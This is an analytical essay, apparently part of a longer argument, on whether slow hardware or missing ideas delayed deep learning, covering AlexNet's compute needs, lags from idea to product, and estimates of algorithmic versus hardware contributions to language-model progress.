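The claim that hardware was the obstacle can be tested directly, because the amount of calculation needed to train AlexNet is known. OpenAI multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes and by 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, then by two and by three as before, to get about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. It also estimates the total from the hardware. Two Nvidia GTX 580 cards ran for five to six days and, at a third of their peak speed, would have performed 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

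Dividing the lower of these figures by another machine's speed gives the time that machine would have needed. The speeds come from Dongarra's tables for the HP workstation, the 2001 edition of those tables for the SGI processor, and TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* for the supercomputer.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| HP 9000/735 workstation, 1993 | 107 million | 139 years |
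| One processor of an SGI Origin 2000, late 1990s | 344 million | 43 years |
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of June 1997 | 1.07 trillion | 5 days |
| One GTX 580 graphics card, 2012, at a third of its peak | 0.52 trillion | 10 days |

These times are rough. Dongarra measured the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, but AlexNet used 32-bit numbers, which some of the older machines could have processed up to twice as fast. OpenAI's data file for *AI and Efficiency* also lists a lower total for AlexNet, equivalent to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would cut each time estimate by about two fifths. With either correction, the run would still have taken decades on an HP workstation.

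Premise 2 is right about AlexNet for an ordinary university researcher. If the SGI processor's successors had only doubled in speed every two years from 1997, one of them could have trained AlexNet in about three months by 2012. The switch to graphics chips cut the training time to days and made it practical to try many designs.

A rich institution could have had the computing power to train AlexNet much earlier. In 1997, 15 years before AlexNet, the supercomputer ASCI Red matched the speed of the two graphics cards AlexNet used. Its owner used it for work on the United States' nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. TOP500 lists ASCI Red with 7,264 processor cores, and nobody in 1997 had experience of spreading one neural network over so many. Still, at a tenth of its measured speed, it would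 have finished training AlexNet in about seven weeks.

Computing on AlexNet's scale was in commercial use well before 2012. Epoch AI lists two language models from 2007, trained on 400 and 1,500 processors, that used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, both more than AlexNet. They relied on counts of word sequences rather than neural networks. A convolutional network that a Swiss group trained on four chips in 2011 used only about an eighteenth of AlexNet's total. By the late 2000s, anyone willing to spend heavily could get the machines AlexNet needed, but those who had them were using them for other methods.

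Better methods would also have reduced the hardware required. By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. With the methods of 2019, the SGI processor would have needed about one year instead of 43 years. A 16-processor version of the same machine, which ran at 3.1 billion operations a second in Dongarra's test, would have needed about six weeks. A well-equipped laboratory of the late 1990s could have matched AlexNet if it had known these methods and had a million labelled photographs. It would have struggled to collect the photographs, since digital cameras were rare and the web was small.

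LSTM translation supports the objection much better. OpenAI estimates that training Google's 2016 translation system took about 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, partly because the system learned from so much text. ASCI Red would have needed about 200 years to perform them. No institution could have built that system in 1997, however strongly it believed in neural networks. A smaller system would probably have translated less well than the methods already in use.

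For later hardware, the limit was mostly money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* examines how large a model a company could have trained on GTX 580 cards if cost were no concern. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*, the simulation indicated that 2012 technology could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading LLM of 2023. Nobody would have paid for it, because nobody in 2012 had reason to expect such a large network to be useful.

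### Rebuilding the digit reader of 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, repeated LeCun's 1989 experiment to find out how much 33 years of progress would have helped. The original network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of digits, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits. The original images no longer existed, so Karpathy shrank digits from a larger collection. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster, and the network misread 4.1% of the test digits.

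The extra speed did not affect accuracy by itself, because the network, the number of images and the number of passes stayed the same. Karpathy then added newer methods one after another, using the same 7,291 images. A different measure of error and a better procedure for adjusting the weights reduced mistakes to 3.6%. Randomly shifting the images by a pixel, so that the set varied between passes, reduced them to 2.2%. Dropout and a simpler type of neuron reduced them to 1.6%. Together, the newer methods removed about 60% of the errors but required nearly four times as much training, which in 1989 would have taken 12 days instead of three.

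More data also helped. Using 50,000 images with the 1989 methods cut the error from 4.1% to 2.7%, and adding the newer methods cut it to 1.25%. By that point Karpathy had run out of easy improvements, and he concluded that going much further would take a larger network and therefore a more powerful computer.

Somebody with Karpathy's knowledge could therefore have made most of these gains on the hardware of 1989. Acquiring that knowledge was the slow part, and slow hardware contributed to the delay. A thousand trial runs of the digit reader would take about 25 hours on Karpathy's laptop but would have taken more than eight years on the Sun. Some of the improvement that looks like better methods may be a delayed result of faster machines, which makes hardware's share of progress hard to measure.

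The experiment probably overstates how much the newer methods help. Karpathy chose techniques he already knew to work, and he tuned them on the same 2,007 digits he used to score them. Reading digits is also an easy task. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as many operations as training the digit reader, and no known improvement in method would make up for a difference that large.

### Waiting for data

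Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, blames a shortage of data for much of the delay. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he looked at six well-known AI successes and counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available.

| Success | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
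| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's system plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the right algorithm often lies unused in the literature until someone assembles the data for it. If so, building datasets would speed up AI far more than inventing algorithms.

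Six hand-picked, famous successes are a weak basis for this conclusion. He also dated each algorithm from its earliest version, although the successful systems used later variants, but dated some datasets from their latest version. Watson's data, for example, included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, but he counted from an update one year before the contest. Leaving out Watson and the Google translation system, whose data dated from the year it succeeded, raises the average data lag only from 2.7 to 3.8 years, so these two cases alone don't account for the gap in his figures.

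A more basic problem is that the lag from any one ingredient says little about the others. A demonstration cannot come before the last thing it needs:

demonstration date = latest of (method, data, hardware, know-how) + time to do the work

The last ingredient of a breakthrough to arrive will have a short lag between its arrival and the breakthrough. The ImageNet pictures went online three years before AlexNet, the GTX 580 went on sale less than two years before it, and dropout was new in 2012, the year AlexNet appeared. Wissner-Gross's reasoning treats a shorter lag as a sign of a tighter limit, so hardware would have limited AlexNet more than data did, and know-how more than either. But all three arrived within about three years of one another, so which mattered most can't be determined from the dates.

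He also predicted that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to write long human-level compositions, sit standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. LLMs have since done much of this, and huge quantities of text were essential. But they also needed the transformer, which did not yet exist, and far more computing power than any system he discussed.

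### Lags since 2012

After 2012, researchers had fast chips, growing datasets and plenty of colleagues who believed in neural networks. If shortages of these had caused the earlier delays, later ideas should have reached use sooner. The table lists six techniques behind today's systems. "Idea" is the year of the first paper with a recognisable version of the method, and "operation" is the year of its first prominent use in a product.

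| Technique | Idea | Demonstration | Operation | Idea to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | 2014 | 2016, Google's translation service | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019, Google Search | 2 years |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2017 | 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT models | 5 years |
| Diffusion image models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion | 7 years |
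| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2022, Microsoft's translation service | 31 years |
| Chain of thought | 2022 | 2022 | 2024, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model | 2 years |

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network in 2014. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention but dropped the step-by-step memory, so chips could process all the words of a sentence at once. It took until then mainly because researchers lacked the idea, not because they lacked the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training the original transformer took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 15 times AlexNet's total. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done this in about 11 weeks, although their small memories would have made it awkward.

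Google had been using transformers in its search engine for three years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI had spent much of the five years after the transformer was introduced making its models larger, from about 100 million weights in 2018 to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. That part of the delay came mostly from the need for more chips and money. OpenAI spent the rest of the time teaching the models to follow instructions.

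Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a simulated figure could learn to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. People looked at pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the figure practised to score well on those predictions. The method needed few changes to work on text, but the language models of 2017 were too weak to benefit much from it. OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its business customers in January 2022.

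Diffusion models took about seven years to go from first publication to products. Training adds noise to a picture in many small steps and teaches a network to reverse them, so that the trained network can turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, but rival methods produced sharper images. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training task to predicting the added noise and used a stronger network, and the pictures became competitive. Products followed in 2022, after other groups had collected huge sets of captioned images and learned to run the process on compressed pictures.

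Mixture of experts is the only technique in the table with a lag as long as deep learning's. In 1991, Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed using a small network to select which of several specialist networks should process each input. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues used this idea to build a very large network in which only a few specialists process each word, so it takes little more computation to run than a small one. For most of the 26 years in between, networks were too small to gain much from leaving most of their weights idle. Shazeer's group also had to stop the selecting network from sending nearly everything to the same few specialists. This case fits the objection's account well, because the idea had little use until much larger machines were available.

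Chain of thought took the least time to go from an idea to a new kind of product. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models solved many more mathematics problems when given examples with the working written out. Small models gained little or nothing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Most of the work in between went into that training, which relies on problems whose answers a computer can check.

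The median time from idea to working use is 3.5 years, though 26 years passed between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet. Nearly all the variation is in the time from idea to demonstration, which ranged from zero to 26 years. Once a technique worked well, it came into use in two to five years. The deep learning of the previous decade followed a similar pattern, with speech recognition going from prototype to product in two years and image recognition in one. If a new fundamental technique takes decades, the record suggests that those decades will come before anyone has shown it working.

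### Why the recent lags look short

A table of techniques in use contains only successes. It omits capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that keeps track of how the parts of an object fit together. Hinton and two colleagues published a promising version in 2017, but capsule networks have not entered wide use. Leaving out such ideas makes a typical new idea look faster to reach use and more likely to succeed than it is. This matters less to premise 4, which concerns the technique that eventually works, but some of today's failures may still succeed after a long lag.

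The table also can't yet include recent ideas that will take decades to reach use. Five of its six ideas date from 2014 or later, so none of those could have shown a lag of more than 12 years by 2026. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that researchers publish ideas at a steady rate from 2012 to 2026, that every idea eventually works, and that its lag is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 years. The true average lag would be 15 years, but only 23% of the ideas would have reached use by 2026, with an average lag of 4.7 years. That average is low because only ideas published at least L years before 2026 can show a lag of L years, and the number of such ideas is proportional to 14 − L.

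The five recent techniques in the table took an average of 3.6 years to reach working use. The model would produce a similar average, even though its lags have not shortened. The table therefore shows that some important ideas now reach use within a few years, but not that most do. The recent examples may leave out slower ideas like mixture of experts, the only old idea in the table.

The largest uncertainty is when an idea begins. Schmidhuber, in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), dates the roots of LSTM to 1991, six years before the paper that named it. A later version of his *Annotated history of modern AI* also dates a form of the transformer to March 1991 and pre-training, "the P in ChatGPT", to April of that year. Schmidhuber is describing his own group's work and has a stake in early dates, but there are real similarities between his 1991 network and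 some later transformers. The perceptron also has two possible dates. University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* gives 1957, a year before Rosenblatt's best-known paper.

If every technique were dated from a distant precursor, the median lag to operation would be about 20 years instead of 3.5, even though the dates of first use would stay the same. Attention and the transformer would go back to 1991. Learning from human feedback would go back to 2008, when Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a system that people trained by signalling approval. Chain of thought would go back to 2017, with models that wrote out their reasoning for algebra problems. Wissner-Gross, who also counted from the earliest version of each algorithm, found a similar average of 18 years.

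Either way of counting the lag can be reasonable, but each has a different starting point. A 20-year lag should be counted from the distant ancestor of the next technique, which may have been published in the 1990s or 2000s, in which case much of the lag has already passed. A lag counted from the first recognisable version should be shorter, though perhaps not as short as 3.5 years. A forecast of 20 years from today would be right only if even the distant ancestor has yet to appear.

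## How much of AI progress is due to computing power

Premise 2 of the objection is that deep learning came to work mainly because hardware got faster. AlexNet supports this better than Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader does. Researchers have since tried to measure how much hardware and ideas each contributed across hundreds of language models. Their estimates of the yearly savings in compute from better methods range from less than twofold to sixtyfold, largely because the researchers count different things.

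### Better chips and bigger budgets

The objection's word "hardware" covers both how good the chips are and how many of them somebody will pay for. The compute used to train notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use in their calculations. The amount of calculation that a dollar buys grew much more slowly, by about 30% a year. That figure comes from Epoch AI, and Steven Byrnes quotes it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Dividing one rate by the other gives

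4.1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.2

so the remaining 3.2-fold a year came from buying more chips, running them for longer and keeping them busier. Over ten years at these rates, cheaper calculation multiplies compute by 14, and everything else multiplies it by nearly 100,000.

Since the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so each factor's share of the growth can be given as a percentage. The logarithm of 1.3 is 19% of the logarithm of 4.1, so better chips account for about a fifth of the growth. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, implies a 32-fold improvement in ten years, which would raise the chips' share to a quarter.

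Before 2012, growth in computing power depended more on better chips than on higher spending, and AlexNet's inventors needed cheaper computation rather than a large budget. Since then, most of the growth has come from companies that saw good results and decided to spend more. This matters for the objection because engineers need many years to make chips a hundred times better, but a rich company with a reason to do so can buy a hundred times as many chips much sooner.

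### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Researchers compare ideas with hardware by measuring how much compute an idea saves. Suppose an old training algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm, written f(C), is C divided by the compute the new algorithm needs to reach the same level. If f(C) is 2, the new algorithm needs half the compute. "Algorithm" here includes the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the choice between a larger model and more training text.

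The gain from an improvement can be the same for every compute budget C (scale-invariant) or grow with C (scale-dependent). A scale-dependent improvement might save half of a small budget and 99% of a large one, so a researcher who tested it only on small models would badly underestimate it.

Most studies of language models measure performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of L means the model typically gives that token a probability of e^(−L), which is about 0.5% at a loss of 5.3.

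The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from an established formula for the loss of a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms make N and D count for more each year, as if the model and its data were growing exponentially. The best-fitting rate implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. They found that growth in compute contributed more, since compute rose about ten-million-fold over the same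 period.

Their formula assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. They also tried versions in which the effect of scale could differ between designs or change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. The historical record alone can hardly show which version is right, because newer models nearly always used more compute as well as better methods.

### Experiments with old and new designs

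In experiments called ablations, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer type of neuron by 1.17. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment made almost no difference.

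The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product implies the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one with four older components, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring the gains separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

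At this scale, all the changes tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Multiplying this by published estimates for three untested changes (2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens) gave a total of only about 76, far below 22,000.

They then looked for the missing gains in larger models. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. In both cases the loss followed a curve of the form

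L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

This small difference in exponents has a large effect. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 reduces the avoidable part from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. For this, the LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much compute, and the transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6. This agrees with the reported results, in which the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the higher loss and 29 times at the lower one. By contrast, the modern transformer and the version with older components had almost the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 seem to help models of all sizes about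 equally.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of text. For a developer with ten times the compute, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended in 2020 making the model about 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind group led by Jordan Hoffmann found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Kaplan's rule does little harm near the scale at which he tested it, but the harm grows with the amount of compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely developers followed either rule, so researchers can calculate the gain from the correction but have not measured it.

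### The 3,360-fold reconstruction

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They estimate that the methods of 2023 are about 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale.

| Change | Gain at the compute of 2023 | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
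| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the gain. The percentage uses logarithms because the gains multiply. Without those two changes, the remaining improvements would have made training only 2.6 times as efficient.

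If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the growing benefit of two inventions as companies spent more on compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same improvements give only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain over ten years, so people training small models benefited more from better chips than from new ideas.

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips, and a model with a loss of 5.3 can barely predict text. The reconstruction extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times as much compute, so even a slight error in an exponent changes the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860.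 The estimate of 22,000 lies within that range, so the experiments do not refute it. In every version, however, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have published very little on how to scale up LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. In the reconstruction's favour, the curves show the transformer to be 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, close to the 60 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated from the historical record.

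The reconstruction probably underestimates the gain from mixture of experts, which it fixes at a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold at 10²² operations, and the other puts it at 20-fold at only 10²⁰. Scale can also reduce the value of an idea. Forethought cites a finding that filtering out poor training text helps small models but stops helping when there is enough compute.

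### Estimates of much faster progress

Studies that use test scores instead of loss have found faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-5 stands about one point above GPT-4. They first looked at three families of models from Meta. Within each family the training method was the same and only the compute varied, so they could measure how much ability extra compute buys. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. The leading models improved by a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Converted into compute, this improvement is

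e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

Estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which family supplies the conversion rate. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gave a central estimate of 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. Ho and colleagues also assume that gains do not depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

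The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability, the analyst fitted a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement. After considering other evidence, the analyst expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

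"Catch-up" in MIRI's title refers to the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a larger model has already done. Developers can reduce that compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives an early example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation can therefore cut the compute needed for an existing ability by a factor of more than thirty without helping anyone reach a new one.

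Trends fitted to only a few models are also very sensitive to chance. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The formula in the 2024 study has a different problem, because it assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given date. If companies with more compute also tend to have better methods, the formula can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

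Ho's own guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but he gives a good reason to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. He doubts that the differences between the two designs can explain so large a gain.

### What counts as an algorithm

Byrnes tries to resolve this by separating five kinds of progress that people call algorithmic. The narrowest is change to the learning algorithm itself. He thinks the transformer brought a very large gain, and that all such changes since 2018 have probably brought less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. Another kind is methods that let a model handle much longer inputs, which he considers important but cannot quantify.

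Engineering work that adapts training to particular chips is a separate category. It can speed up a crude program many times over, but the gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Better training data, including distillation, may account for much of the rest. Some advances, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the use of images and tools, are hard to express as savings in computing power.

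Counting the engineering work as algorithmic progress risks counting the same gain twice. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, but connecting them causes delays, and the share in use drops to 40% until better programming restores it to 60%. The company's engineers may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but to an outsider the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Byrnes suspects that such double counting accounts for much of the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put progress at perhaps fourfold a year in 2025. Amodei has far more direct knowledge, and Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training LLMs.

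Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. Only the total is measured; he calculated the hardware factor from a 30% improvement per year over seven years, and chose the other three as plausible guesses that would complete the total.

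Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If these gains multiplied, the newest text and recipe together would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach's ablations had shown the same kind of shortfall among the parts of a transformer.

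| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | Up to 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | 6-fold |
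| MIRI | Cheapest models to repeat an existing ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates are higher when they include more sources of progress. The low ones consider only small amounts of compute or leave out the transformer, the middle ones include the growing benefit of scale, and the highest include distillation and training after the initial text prediction. Each may be roughly right about what it measures. The studies that find faster progress also cover more recent years, so progress may have sped up, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

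The same series of models can show rapid efficiency gains or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains one transformer a year, always with the same mixture-of-experts design and with exponentially growing compute. Relative to an LSTM, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale, but it stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Since the company has invented nothing, only the comparison with the ordinary transformer gives a useful forecast of what it would achieve if its compute stopped growing.

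### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a developer making up for limited hardware with better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export controls. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's training cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o.

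Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they waited for data from one another, which reduced the time lost to the slow connections. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take less time and memory to process.

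The factor of 11 does not isolate the effect of better algorithms, because the two companies trained on different text and DeepSeek used another of its models, R1, to teach V3 how to reason. DeepSeek's "limited hardware" was still powerful by the standards of older models. At 6 operations per active weight for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some seven million times as many as for AlexNet. Josephson argues that the methods that helped most work best at large scale. If so, DeepSeek could do without the best chips, but it could not have made the same savings with a small number of chips.

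The 8-bit arithmetic is hard to classify as either hardware or algorithms. Nvidia had built chips that could do it quickly, but rounding errors can accumulate when a very large model is trained with such imprecise numbers, and DeepSeek had to work out how to prevent this. Neither the chip feature nor the method would have sped up training on this scale much without the other.

### Why a percentage split misleads

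Suppose a developer's computing budget grows 1.3 million-fold, from 10¹⁶ operations to 1.3 × 10²², while its methods improve from the LSTM to those of 2023. By Gundlach's figures, an LSTM would need 20 times as much compute to match the new methods at the small budget, and 3,360 times as much at the large one. To match its new results with an LSTM, the developer would therefore need about 4.4 billion times its original compute (1.3 million × 3,360).

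If we add the new methods before the extra compute, the methods get credit for a factor of 20, which is 13% of the total in log terms, and hardware gets 87%. If we add the extra compute first, the methods get credit for a factor of 3,360, or 37%, and hardware gets 63%. The two calculations describe the same history but differ by a factor of 168. That factor appears only when the developer has both the new methods and the extra compute, so it can't be credited to either alone.

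Some researchers deal with this by averaging over every possible order, which gives what economists call a Shapley value. In the example, the average share for methods is 25%. According to Ho and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used this approach in a 2022 study of image recognition and attributed 25 to 70% of the progress to algorithms, 30 to 55% to compute and 10 to 30% to data. Averaging does not show what would have happened if one ingredient had been missing.

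In some fields, researchers can test directly how much progress comes from hardware and how much from software. A group studying programs that solve logic puzzles ran software from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and software from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. The equivalent test for language models strongly favours hardware. In the example, the old method gains a factor of 1.3 million when run with the new computing budget, while switching to the new methods at the old budget gains a factor of only 20.

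This is good evidence for premise 2, but it assumes that the old method could have used the new computing budget. An LSTM trains word by word, which makes the work hard to spread over thousands of chips, and a count of operations leaves out how long they take. Patel and Han argue that better model designs contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they kept training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking impossibly long. A calculation that gives the LSTM 1.3 × 10²² operations therefore attributes to hardware some progress that also depended on the transformer.

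Ideas also can't be measured in units of compute if the old method stops improving before it matches the better one. No amount of compute would then close the gap, so f(C) has no finite value. The perceptron, for example, could not solve the two-input problem on any computer. Backpropagation's gain over the perceptron on that task is therefore infinite, and a percentage split would attribute none of the progress to hardware.

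### What remains of premise 2

Whether hardware was "mainly" responsible depends on how fast methods improved. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year and methods improved 2.1-fold, hardware accounts for about two thirds of the progress in log terms. If methods improved sixfold a year, as the test scores suggest, it accounts for 44%. These figures describe language models since 2012, while the objection relies mostly on the years from 1986 to 2012. Nobody has a comparable measurement for that period, and the best evidence is still the history of particular systems such as AlexNet.

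On Gundlach's figures, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 3,360 times as much compute to match the methods of the day. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, reaching that level would have taken another six years. If budgets had stayed the same and compute per dollar had grown by 30% a year, it would have taken 31 years. Both estimates assume that an LSTM could have used that much compute, so they are probably too low.

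Premise 2 is therefore right that today's AI could not exist without far more compute than researchers had in 1986. But premise 4 depends on a stronger claim, that researchers in 1986 already had the important ideas and lacked only the machines. They did not have the transformer, and without it much of the later hardware would have been wasted.

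## What today's hardware and AI researchers would do to the next lag

If deep learning had to wait mainly for faster machines, the next technique should have a shorter wait, because companies have now built those machines. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing power that a new technique could use at once. This overhang puts premises 2 and 4 of the objection in tension, because someone who blames more of the old delay on slow hardware should expect less of that delay to recur.

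### The machines already in place

Scott Alexander makes this argument briefly on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up". If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, he expects that any leading company willing to bet on it will quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

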